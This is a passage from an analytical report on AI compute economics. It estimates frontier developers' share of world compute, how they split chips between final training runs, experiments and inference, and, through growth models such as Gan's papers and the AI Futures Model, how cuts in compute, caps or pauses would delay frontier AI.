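You's illustration, in which OpenAI and Anthropic begin with 20% of world compute, is a matter of compound growth. If the two companies' compute multiplies by *a* each year and the world's by *b*, their share after *t* years is

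share = 20% × (a / b)^t

Josh You set *a* = 4 and *b* = 3 because OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year and the world's total compute had tripled in 2025.

Growth in the world's stock of AI compute has slowed since then. According to You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. When yearly additions grow at a steady rate, growth in the total stock approaches that rate, so the stock could not have kept tripling. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, gives the latest yearly growth in the stock as 2.6-fold. Dean had projected slower growth of 2.25-fold a year to the end of 2027. The leading companies have kept up their pace. You also finds that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, and a dollar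 buys more compute each year as chips improve.

| Leaders' yearly growth | World's yearly growth | Years from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3× | 4.8 |
| 4× | 2.6× | 3.2 |
| 4× | 2.25× | 2.4 |
| 3× | 2.6× | 9.7 |

How long the buffer lasts depends heavily on the gap between the leaders' growth rate and the world's. If the leaders slow to threefold growth, close to what the rent-based estimates imply for OpenAI in 2025, the buffer lasts for most of a decade. If they stay at fourfold while the world grows 2.6-fold, it is mostly gone by early 2029.

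Dylan Patel, who founded SemiAnalysis, expects the buffer to run out sooner. He predicts that OpenAI and Anthropic will control most of the world's available AI compute by 2028, according to *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*, a chart story on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. The prediction assumes that the industry adds 30 gigawatts in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 70 in 2028, that the two companies are taking half of the additions by the end of 2027, and that new chips do three to five times as much computing per watt as the previous generation. Because the newest chips quickly come to provide most of the total compute, a company's share of the total soon approaches its share of recent additions but cannot overtake it. To control most of the compute, the two companies would therefore have to take clearly more than half of the additions in 2028.

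Based on Anthropic's borrowing, Epoch AI argues that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. By Forlini's count, Anthropic has committed $542 billion to $567 billion to future compute and infrastructure, including $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031.

Once the buffer is gone, frontier developers absorb almost the full effect of changes in infrastructure spending. If two companies held 80% of world compute and faced the same 8% shortfall, they would have to raise their share to 87% to avoid losing any chips, and few other users would be left to outbid. A change in the infrastructure share around 2030 could therefore affect frontier training much more than the same change in 2026.

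### How developers divide their chips

The estimates of OpenAI's spending in 2024 come from investor documents that journalists saw. The documents date from September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter are projections. The company expected to spend $3 billion on training and $1.8 billion on inference. It also recorded $1 billion for research compute, a cost it was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts actual research spending at $2 billion and total R&D compute spending at $5 billion. Over three years, the total would be $6 billion.

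R&D took about 74% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025, which left roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents for R&D at the end of 2025. Research compute still grew about threefold that year, less than the 4.5-fold growth in total compute, because customers used a larger share. As a result, research had almost a third less compute than it would have had under the 2024 split. A fall in infrastructure's share of investment from 80% to 70% would have cut research compute by only an eighth.

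To estimate how much of OpenAI's R&D compute went to final training runs, Epoch AI added up the runs behind the models the company released between spring 2024 and spring 2025. GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the total. Satellite images and an outside estimate of Microsoft's data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, suggested a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. The geometric mean of each range gives a cost of about $390 million. The other models, including GPT-4o and the o-series reasoning models, bring the total to about $500 million.

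Denain and Wu then repeated the exercise for MiniMax and Z.ai, using their stock market filings.

| | R&D compute | Period | Final runs as a share of R&D compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 2024 | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | July 2024–June 2025 | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | October 2024–September 2025 | 22.6% |

They matched each company's spending to models released one quarter later, since a developer pays for a run months before it releases the model. They then simulated the cost of the runs 50,000 times. Each simulation used a single rent and a single utilisation rate for all of a company's models, because they judged that these depend more on the market and the period than on the model. This keeps the error bars wide, because an error in the rent shifts the cost of every run in the same direction and so doesn't average out.

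Much of MiniMax's higher figure comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which Denain and Wu estimate cost between $5 million and $51 million to train, with a median of $18 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a range of 6% to 24%. That is probably too low, because the calculation removes the Hailuo training runs but leaves the Hailuo experiments in the R&D total. The cost of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from a score, is also uncertain. Denain and Wu assume that it uses chips much less efficiently than ordinary training, but their article gives a utilisation of 5–20% in one place and 1–10% in another. The lower range would make those runs more expensive and raise the final runs' share.

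These are shares of spending, and the share of calculations is probably higher. If chips ran at 30% of top speed in final runs and 15% in the rest of R&D, spending a tenth of the money on final runs would buy 18% of the calculations. A tenth of spending is a reasonable working figure for a leading company, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two because it is based on only three companies, one of them at the frontier.

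### The part that reaches a final run

OpenAI had between 10% and 15% of the world's working compute at the end of 2025, depending on the installation lag. Half of it went to R&D and about a tenth of that to final runs:

10–15% × 1/2 × 1/10 = 0.5–0.75%

So the runs that produced one leading developer's models used well under 1% of the world's AI compute. If OpenAI has the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, the median estimate, its final runs get about 87,000 of them working all year. This report's earlier estimate of 125,000 used the 2024 split, when R&D had a larger share. Even a developer with 15% of world compute, the 2024 R&D share and MiniMax's share for final runs would use only about 2.5% of the world's compute on those runs. If all five developers divided their compute as OpenAI does, their final runs together would use about 2% of the world's chips.

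Frontier training uses such a small share of a developer's chips that the developer can make its runs much bigger without any new chips. The table shows different ways to allocate the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

| Choice | Final runs | Experiments and other R&D | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 87,000 | 783,000 | 870,000 |
| Double the runs, using experiments | 174,000 | 696,000 (−11%) | 870,000 |
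| Double the runs, using inference | 174,000 | 783,000 | 783,000 (−10%) |
| Five times the runs, using experiments | 435,000 | 435,000 (−44%) | 870,000 |
| All R&D into runs | 870,000 | 0 | 870,000 |

Training compute for the largest models grows fivefold a year. At that rate, a doubling equals about five months of growth, a fivefold increase equals a year, and a tenfold increase equals 17 months. A developer that gets such an increase by moving chips into training can do so only once, because it can't move the same chips again the following year.

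Yearly averages also overstate how much compute a final run could use, because the run needs all its chips at the same time. OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2024 and 386,000 at the end, so it probably had around 200,000 in the summer, when it was training GPT-4.5. That run used between a fifth and a half of the fleet. OpenAI could have made it two to five times larger by stopping everything else, and going beyond that would have required training for longer. However, developers often use fewer chips than they could. Meta announced a cluster of 100,000 H100s for training frontier models, but Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest run it disclosed in 2025, used 32,000.

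Moving chips out of experiments slows discovery. OpenAI was spending nine times as much on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models as on final runs. It could have shifted the balance at any time, which suggests that it expected more from another experiment than from a larger run. With GPT-5, it seems to have moved further away from large final runs, since that model probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5. But the split may partly reflect practical limits, such as the size of the largest single cluster or the risk of wasting months on a failed run, so it doesn't prove that experiments are worth more.

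Outsiders can more directly estimate how much revenue a developer loses by taking chips from customers. Forlini reports that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026 and had revenue of $11.6 billion. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, reports that compute had risen to 58% of revenue by the third quarter. If half of that compute was serving customers, each dollar spent on inference brought in about $3.40. Anthropic now spends close to $40 billion a year on compute. If final runs take 5% of it, doubling their compute by taking chips from customers would move $2 billion of compute and give up nearly $7 billion of revenue. That revenue would be enough to rent more than three times as much compute as the developer moved.

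The true loss would be smaller at first, because a sensible company would start by taking chips from its least valuable users, such as those on free plans, and could raise prices for the others. But there would still be a real loss, because Axios reported in April 2026 that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet demand, so few inference chips are idle.

A small cut in a developer's compute supply need not affect its final training runs much. If a lower infrastructure share reduced OpenAI's entire fleet by an eighth, with no buffer, inference and R&D would each fall by an eighth, leaving R&D with 761,000 H100-equivalents. If OpenAI kept its final runs at 87,000, experiments would fall from 783,000 to 674,000, a cut of 14% instead of the 12.5% they would take if final runs shrank too. The next model would finish training on the same date. The delay would come later, because OpenAI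 would lack the results of the experiments it didn't run.

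## Growth models: how far a changed share moves the date

A loss of compute delays a developer by the time it takes to make up the loss through growth. Suppose its compute grows fourfold a year, as OpenAI's did, and its software efficiency grows threefold, a middling estimate. Its effective training compute, the product of the two, then grows 12-fold a year.

### The delay from a single cut

If compute falls once by a factor k and then grows at its old rate, the delay in years is

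delay = ln k / (ln 4 + ln 3)

The numerator is the size of the loss, and the denominator is the growth per year. Halving compute (k = 2) delays arrival by 0.28 years, or about 3.3 months.

That figure assumes that software still improves threefold a year when the developer has only half as many chips for experiments. At the other extreme, software progress depends entirely on experiment compute. A developer that loses half its chips today then has as many as it had six months ago, and it stays six months behind its old path. Its discoveries also come six months late, so software growth no longer helps it catch up, and the delay is ln 2 / ln 4, or half a year.

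Most growth models describe the link between compute and software with a law that economists use for research in general:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is software efficiency and E is the compute a developer uses for experiments. Doubling E multiplies the speed of discovery by 2^λ. Each doubling of A divides the percentage growth in A from the same research by 2^β, because ideas become harder to find.

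Dividing both sides by A gives a software growth rate proportional to E^λ / A^β. This rate is steady only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, which happens when software's growth rate is λ/β times that of experiment compute. Fourfold growth in compute and threefold growth in software are therefore consistent with steady growth if λ/β = ln 3 / ln 4, or about 0.79.

The law also describes how a cut works through to software. If experiment compute falls by a factor k at time zero and then grows at its old rate g, software after t years is this fraction of what it would have been:

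[k^(−λ) + (1 − k^(−λ)) × e^(−λgt)]^(1/β)

With λ at one half, and β therefore at 0.63, a developer that loses half its compute falls behind as follows.

| Time since compute halved | Distance behind the old path |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 3.3 months |
| One year | 4.6 months |
| Two years | 5.2 months |
| Many years | 6 months |

The smaller training runs account for 3.3 months of the delay, and experiments that the developer never ran account for the rest. A milestone a few months away therefore slips less than one several years away, even though the cut happens once.

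A fall in the infrastructure share from 80% to 70% removes an eighth of the compute and delays frontier AI by about three weeks under the first formula and five under the second. Both delays would be shorter if the frontier developer made up part of the loss by outbidding other users for compute.

If OpenAI protected its final training runs and cut experiments by 14% instead, software would eventually be 11% less efficient than otherwise (with λ/β at 0.79). That amounts to a delay of about two and a half weeks, half the five-week figure, and it would build up gradually.

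### A lasting fall in growth

Suppose instead that compute growth drops from fourfold to twofold a year and stays there. If software still improves threefold a year, effective training compute grows sixfold instead of 12-fold, and every remaining wait is ln 12 / ln 6 = 1.39 times as long. If software progress slows in proportion to compute growth, its exponential growth rate halves, from threefold to 1.7-fold a year, and every remaining wait doubles.

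| Change | Software unaffected | Software follows compute |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure share falls once from 80% to 70% | 3 weeks | 5 weeks |
| Compute halves once | 3.3 months | 6 months |
| Growth falls from 4× to 2×, milestone 1 year away | 4.6 months | 1 year |
| Growth falls from 4× to 2×, milestone 3 years away | 14 months | 3 years |

The last column slightly overstates the delay for near milestones, because software growth takes time to slow down.

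A fall in the share of new investment spent on infrastructure could not by itself halve compute growth for long, because the share would have to halve roughly every year, from 80% to 40%, 20% and then 10%.

### Time horizons

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon on software tasks doubled about every seven months. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) asked how slower compute growth would affect that trend.

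They assume that the time horizon depends on effective training compute, A × C, where C is training compute, and that software follows the research law above with experiment compute as its only input. The time horizon's growth rate is then

horizon growth = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

where γ is the percentage increase in time horizon from 1% more training compute. Software growth settles at λ/β times the growth of experiment compute. If training and experiments keep constant shares of R&D compute, both grow at the same rate as the total, and

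horizon growth = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute

Both growth rates had been roughly constant for OpenAI since 2018, so γ must have been constant too. Whitfill and colleagues infer from this that time-horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, so halving compute growth halves time-horizon growth.

Two straight trend lines can't establish that on their own, because staff numbers and the supply of training data also grew steadily over those years, and either could have driven part of the trend. The causal claim comes from the research law, and the trends only help estimate its parameters.

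The law can be tested without waiting for compute growth to slow down. It predicts that among models trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute, the time horizon should rise with compute along a straight line on logarithmic scales, with the same slope for different families of models. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of downloadable models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They estimated most of the time horizons from benchmark scores and measured Llama's directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. A single slope fitted to all 30 data points explained 90.6% of the variation that remained after allowing each model and benchmark its own starting level.

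The largest models did slightly worse than the line predicted. One possible reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the largest model had too little data for its size and wasted some compute. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same accuracy at predicting text, and R² rose to 0.949. The fit is good over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it covers only two model families, neither at today's frontier. Whitfill and colleagues do not treat it as decisive.

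The slope, γ, is about 0.45, so doubling training compute lengthens the time horizon by about 37%. That equals 3.2 months of progress when the horizon doubles every seven months. The simple formula gives 3.3 months, and a close match is expected because the slope and the trend together imply that software improved about 3.5-fold a year. The 95% interval for that software figure runs from about twofold to 37-fold, so the match is weaker evidence than it appears.

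Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported by journalists, and assumed that the amount of compute a dollar buys would keep growing at its 2018–2025 rate. On those projections, compute grows at about its old pace until 2028 and then more slowly. A model with a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay for the same horizon is seven years. The delay for a one-week horizon is only about two years, because models reach it before much of the slowdown has happened.

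These delays grow if extra compute yields less at larger scales. Whitfill and colleagues fitted a curve that bends downwards, which matched the Llama and Qwen data a little better (R² = 0.972) and raised the delay to a one-week horizon from two years to seven. A slight bend in the data from these older models can therefore move the forecast more than any plausible change in the infrastructure share.

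The model's best division of R&D compute also differs from how OpenAI spent it. In the model, the long-run time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by experiment compute raised to λ/β. An earlier estimate for OpenAI put λ/β at about 0.95, which would make the best division close to half and half. OpenAI spent roughly a tenth on final training runs and nine-tenths on everything else, which would be the best division only if λ/β were about 9. Either OpenAI overspends on experiments or, more likely, much of what it records as experiments also helps to train later models.

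### What if labour matters too?

The forecast assumes that researchers, human or artificial, are never what limits progress. This rules out a software-only acceleration, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their own software faster and faster without extra chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is open to dispute and that their forecast holds only until such an acceleration begins.

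They also tried a version in which research needs both compute and staff, with staff weighted at about two-thirds and growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then cuts time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The number of human staff grows too slowly to change the result much, but the number of AI systems doing research could grow faster. If research labour grew tenfold a year and compute fourfold, halving compute growth would cut time-horizon growth by only about 28% under the same equation.

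This equation lets labour replace compute without limit, which is an optimistic assumption. In the AI Futures Model, a simulation by the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, extra coding labour alone can raise research effort at most 15-fold, after which adding programmers doesn't help without more compute.

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, software progress speeds up only if a single number, r, is above 1. r falls as ideas become harder to find and as researchers duplicate each other's work. If labour were the only input, r would equal λ/β, or 0.95 on the OpenAI estimate, just below that threshold. With compute fixed and labour given two-thirds of the weight, r drops to about 0.64, and progress would slow down even with AI systems doing all the work. Other estimates of these numbers would reverse that result. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks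 Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calls a shortage of compute the best objection to a software-only acceleration, but argues that it would probably limit progress only in the late stages.

### Cutting R&D compute to a tenth

In a modified version of the AI Futures Model, cutting a developer's R&D compute to a tenth makes progress about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. The cut applies equally to experiments, to the chips that run automated researchers and to final training runs.

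The modification matters because models of AI progress usually multiply all the training compute a developer has ever used by its current software efficiency. That works badly for a sudden cut. Dividing the accumulated total by ten would mean that the developer lost its best model overnight. Leaving the total alone would let every new algorithm improve training runs that finished years ago, so the cut would hardly matter. The modified version instead adds up effective training compute as the developer uses it:

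dQ/dt = T × A

Q is effective training compute so far, T is training compute per year and A is software efficiency. A better algorithm improves only the calculations that come after it.

The cut initially slows progress to a tenth of its previous rate, because T falls by the same factor. Progress then partly recovers as better software raises the value of each new calculation. If T stays constant, progress settles where Q and A grow at the same rate, g, and TA/Q = g.

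Comparing two developers at the same capability, one with k times the other's compute, gives a formula for the lasting slowdown, N.

1. The better-equipped developer has TA/Q = g. The other has (T/k)A′/Q = g′, where g′ = g/N. Since Q is the same for both, A′/A = k/N. The poorer developer needs better software to reach the same capability.
2. By the research law, the poorer developer's software grows more slowly for two reasons. It has less experiment compute, which divides the growth rate by k^λ, and its software is already better, which divides it by (k/N)^β.
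3. So N = k^λ × (k/N)^β. Collecting the powers of N gives N^(1+β) = k^(λ+β), and therefore

N = k^((λ+β)/(1+β))

The formula gives sensible results at both extremes. If ideas become harder to find extremely quickly (β very large), the exponent approaches 1 and progress slows by the full factor of ten, because the developer can't make up for missing chips with better software. If ideas never become harder to find (β near zero), N is k^λ, so progress slows only as much as research effort does.

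A sixfold slowdown from a tenfold cut implies an exponent of log 6 / log 10, or 0.78, so halving R&D compute makes progress 2^0.78 = 1.7 times slower (80% interval 1.5 to 1.9). At the central value, the poorer developer in the tenfold case has 1.7 times better software when it reaches each capability than the richer developer had at that point. Making those extra software improvements takes up much of its time.

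The estimate compares a developer whose compute is frozen at its current level when it reaches a milestone with one whose compute is frozen at a tenth of that level. If compute instead grew fourfold a year, a developer that lost nine-tenths of its chips once would be back at its old level in ln 10 / ln 4 = 1.7 years. Its progress would then run at normal speed, about 20 months behind. Applying the sixfold figure to a cut in the infrastructure share would therefore greatly exaggerate the delay.

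The slowdown is fairly steady across capability levels, at 5.2 to 6 times with the central settings. It falls to about five times if the cut comes two years before AI fully automates coding. The calculation treats development as one continuous training run. A developer that had to train a new model from scratch on a tenth of the chips would slow down more, so the true slowdown is probably somewhat larger.

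The freeze can cause a longer delay than the cut, and the length of that delay depends heavily on when the freeze begins. In one run of the AI Futures Model, full automation of coding arrived in 2030 if compute kept growing and in 2039 if growth in experiment and training compute stopped at the start of 2027. Stopping growth two years later delayed the milestone by only about a year. The model's current median dates are much earlier than 2030, so the run is useful for comparing delays but not as a forecast.

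### Moving chips to customers, and pausing one run

Developers can also reduce R&D compute without owning fewer chips. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies use at most 15% of their compute to make models more capable, and most of the rest for customers and safety research. They estimate that such a cap from January 2027 would delay the period of rapid AI-driven research by about a year. In their example, an uncapped company uses 64% of its compute to make models more capable, so the cap would cut that share by a factor of 4.3.

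The simple formulas give a similar answer. According to *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), the AI Futures Model uses a fixed projection in which compute grows about 2.8-fold a year. At that rate, a 4.3-fold cut in compute would delay frontier AI by about eight months if software still improves threefold a year and about 17 months if software follows compute, a range that includes one year. By contrast, lowering the infrastructure share from 80% to 70% cuts compute by a factor of only 1.14.

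Anthropic's pause in late 2026 had a much smaller effect. The company delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the AI Futures Project's modelling puts the median delay to dangerous capabilities at two to three days, and thinks this is a slight underestimate.

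A delay of two or three days from the pause is consistent with a sixfold slowdown from the tenfold cut because the pause affects much less compute, and only temporarily. During the pause, Anthropic continued its research and kept its chips, which it could use for experiments. The tenfold cut permanently removes most experiments and most training. If final runs take about a tenth of R&D compute, stopping them for 42 days loses about four days' worth of R&D compute, even if the chips sit idle. The delayed run also benefits from six more weeks of discoveries.

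A short wait can cause more delay than a long one if it recurs. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new model for research on making AI more capable. Lifland estimates that keeping this rule throughout the period of AI-driven research would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same project's model and estimated that the 14-day rule would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day rule by 126 days. Researchers work with a slightly weaker model during each wait, and the lost progress adds up over successive models.

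### The papers that assume one half

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, published several papers in November 2026 that use a simpler model. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), capability F rises from 0, when AI automates machine learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field:

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

K is a developer's total compute, x is the share it uses to make models more capable, and φ(F) is the factor by which better models speed up research. The exponent ε plays the same role as λ, and Gan sets it at one half, so quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of progress. In the model, compute doubles every six months. Going from 0 to 1 at full speed takes 18 months, a figure Gan takes from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*.

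Gan derives the arrival date T for any research share x:

e^(γT) = 1 + (x₀/x)^ε × (e^(18γ) − 1)

Here x₀ is the full-speed share of 50%, T is in months, and γ is ε times the monthly growth rate of compute. Halving the share to 25% delays arrival by 4.1 months, from 18 months to 22.1. If arrival were further off, the delay would approach six months, the same limit as when software follows compute.

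The formula also makes it easy to see how much depends on the value of one half.

| Research elasticity ε | Arrival if the research share halves | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20.6 months | 2.6 months |
| 0.5 | 22.1 months | 4.1 months |
| 1 | 23.4 months | 5.4 months |

A fourfold difference in ε, which measures how strongly research responds to compute, only about doubles the delay. When ε is higher, a cut slows research more at first, but growth in compute also offsets the loss faster.

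Even very large cuts cause limited delays. Gan finds that a common rule binding three competing labs would lengthen the time to frontier AI from 18 months to 69. In the formula, a delay that long requires cutting the research share to about 0.06%, roughly 1/800 of its full-speed level. Lowering the infrastructure share from 80% to 70% reduces compute by an eighth and adds just over three weeks.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses the same equation to show why growing compute keeps delays so short. A lab that starts a year late has four times the compute it would have had on time. It can therefore follow the original path exactly, one year behind, by using one-eighth of its compute for research instead of one-half.

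Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds a rival country that starts six months behind and learns from the leader's discoveries. At first, about 81% of the rival's progress comes from this learning. If the leader stops, the rival needs 12 months to catch up, or only 4.4 months if it has as much compute as the leader. None of the delay formulas above include learning from competitors. A developer that loses chips while its competitors keep theirs can copy some of the ideas it no longer finds itself, so its delay should be shorter than the formulas give. If the infrastructure share is cut for every developer, there is less to copy.

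The three papers share one model, so their agreement on an exponent of one half adds no evidence for it, and Gan's tables list the value as assumed. The AI Futures Model's researchers estimated, partly from surveys, that ten times the experiment compute gives about 2.5 times the research effort, which implies an exponent near 0.4. The models differ much more on frozen compute. Cutting research compute to a tenth makes progress about 3.2 times slower in Gan's model and six times slower in the AI Futures Model. Gan's model counts compute only as an input to research, while the AI Futures Model also counts the compute used to train the resulting models.

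### A model that chooses the investment

All these calculations take the path of compute as given, but investors decide how much to spend partly by watching how well AI is doing. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI and the world economy, derives investment instead of assuming it.

GATE works as a loop. Investment pays for chips, data centres and chip factories, and for research into better hardware and software. Together these produce effective compute. Training compute determines which tasks AI can do, and inference compute determines how many "digital workers" are available to do them. Automation raises the world's output, and part of that output becomes new investment.

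In the model, an imaginary planner chooses at each point in time how much the world consumes, how much it invests, and how to divide the investment between compute, research and ordinary capital such as machines. The planner tries to maximize total consumption over time, with later consumption counting for less. The infrastructure share is therefore a result of the model, rising when chips offer a better return than research and falling when they offer a worse one.

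When spending is divided optimally between chips and research, moving a small amount of money from chips to research barely changes total consumption, because the two have equal returns at the margin. This suggests that a small error in the division lowers consumption much less than an error in total spending. Moving the money could still change the date of a given capability, since the planner values consumption, not speed.

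The planner also faces adjustment costs, which make rapid building expensive. Without them, it could reach its preferred stock of chips immediately.

The best level of investment in GATE is about $25 trillion, around 25 times the world's AI capex in 2026. There is good reason to doubt this figure, because the basic version of GATE assumes a planner who knows exactly how much compute AI will need to automate each task. Real investors don't know this, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that they would probably expand tenfold at a time and check the returns before going further. That would cost far less than expanding a thousandfold and finding that the investment was wasted.

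The planner also counts benefits that no company could collect. Rivals soon adopt any better algorithm a developer finds, so the developer has less reason than the planner to pay for research. *GATE* has optional settings for both problems, and each reduces investment. One makes the planner uncertain about how much compute is needed for automation, and the other makes it ignore part of the wider benefit of research.

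GATE's treatment of software is also weak, because it doesn't model data separately and represents algorithmic progress as a single number that doesn't depend on how much compute a developer uses. Some algorithms appear to help more in larger runs, so GATE could understate the value of chips relative to research.

The AI Futures Model has the opposite problem. Its compute grows on a fixed schedule, so disappointing progress never reduces investment and a breakthrough never increases it. ronbodkin considers this reasonable over about two years, barring a market crash. Over a longer period, a developer that fell behind because of a chip shortage might also earn less and buy fewer chips, so the delay could grow in a way the simple formulas don't include.

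Even if GATE's $25 trillion bought 25 times as many chips at once, which no supplier could deliver, frontier AI would arrive only about 2.3 years sooner if software followed compute, and about 1.3 years sooner if software kept its old pace. Both estimates assume that compute otherwise grows fourfold each year, so the first is ln 25 / ln 4.

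## Experiments on whether chips or researchers limit AI research

Growth models of AI usually set the weights of compute and staff in advance. A developer that moves money from chips to researchers runs fewer experiments but has more people to choose them and learn from them. How much its research slows depends on how well those people can make up for the missing experiments.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which companies change their ratio of chips to researchers when the relative price of the two changes by 1%. If chips become 1% cheaper relative to researchers and companies respond by using 2% more chips per researcher, σ is 2. Chips and researchers are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. When σ is 0, research needs them in fixed proportions, as a haulage firm needs one driver for each lorry.

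### What a wrong split costs

Suppose a developer's research effort is compute^0.6 × labour^0.4, a formula in which σ equals 1. The best split of the research budget then matches the exponents, with 60% going to compute and 40% to people, and gives an effort of 0.6^0.6 × 0.4^0.4, or 0.510. Cutting the compute share to 50% lowers effort to 0.500, a loss of about 2%.

If research instead needs compute and labour in a fixed 60:40 ratio, the same move cuts research output by about 17%, because the developer can run only five-sixths as many experiments as before and its extra researchers have no compute to use.

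| σ | Effort lost at a 50% compute share | Effort lost at a 40% compute share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 4% |
| 1 | 2% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 14% |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 17% | 33% |

Except in the last row, small mistakes reduce research effort only slightly, and doubling a mistake roughly quadruples the loss. If research effort normally triples each year, the developer makes up a 2% loss in about a week and a 17% loss in two months. These figures cover only research effort. Moving money away from chips can also shrink training runs.

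The 60% figure is an assumption. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives labour a weight of 0.7, based on US data in which staff account for about 70% of R&D spending. The best share for compute would then be only 30% of the budget, and a developer that cut its compute share from 60% to 50% would raise its research effort by 11%. But AI developers divide their spending differently from the average laboratory. Of the $7 billion that Anthropic spent in 2025 on R&D compute, staff and other costs, 59% went to compute. If σ is 1 and Anthropic divides its budget well, its weight on compute is close to 0.6.

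### What companies' past choices suggest

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. A company that minimises its costs should respond according to

ln(research compute ÷ staff) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + a constant

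The slope of the line through the companies' data is therefore an estimate of σ. With 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, the estimate was 2.58, which would make compute and researchers strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu's other version of the model counts experiments instead of raw compute. As frontier models grow, a useful test of a new idea may have to grow too, so the same chips can run fewer tests. They measured the number of possible near-frontier experiments as research compute divided by training compute, and added training compute to the equation. In this version, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that research needs chips and researchers in fixed proportions.

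They got similarly opposed answers from most variations of the data:

| Data used | σ, counting compute | σ, counting frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| A different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |

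Calculating compute prices differently lowers σ in the first column from well above 1 to slightly below 1.

The near-zero estimate in the second column has a deeper problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always one-third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of frontier experiments the same for every company in every year, so the data cannot show how companies trade experiments for another input. The estimate is therefore weak evidence about substitution, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that it could be badly wrong.

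Both versions have other weaknesses. The staff counts include people who do no research, and training compute grew over these years for many reasons besides its price. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call the results inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, whose co-authors include Whitfill and Wu.

Researchers' own judgements also provide evidence. The AI Futures Model's exponent of about 0.4 for experiment compute, which is partly based on surveys, implies that halving that compute would cut research effort by about a quarter, compared with a third under the 0.6 exponent above. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed AI researchers about their work and how far AI could automate it. They expected engineering to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and most thought that AI able to pass existing engineering tests would speed up AI research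 significantly. If so, engineers' time was limiting research to some degree in 2024, though this doesn't show how much a shortage of chips would slow it. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, think the data behind this whole debate is less reliable than most people realise, and they recommend experiments as the best way to improve it.

### Ideas that need large runs

Researchers might be unable to replace chips partly because some good ideas look unimpressive in small experiments. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by trying to account for an earlier estimate that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

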